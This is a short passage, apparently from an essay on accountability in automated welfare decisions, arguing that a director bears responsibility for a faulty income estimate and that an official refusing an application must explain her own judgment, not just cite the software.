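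The cook's case is a reason to start with the director, who could have protected every seasonal worker by insisting on a different estimate, whereas the official could protect only those whose letters she had time to find. In the second applicant's case, though, there is no formula for deciding whether money earned for a funeral should count, so an official who refuses the application owes the applicant an explanation of her own judgment and can't just cite the software.
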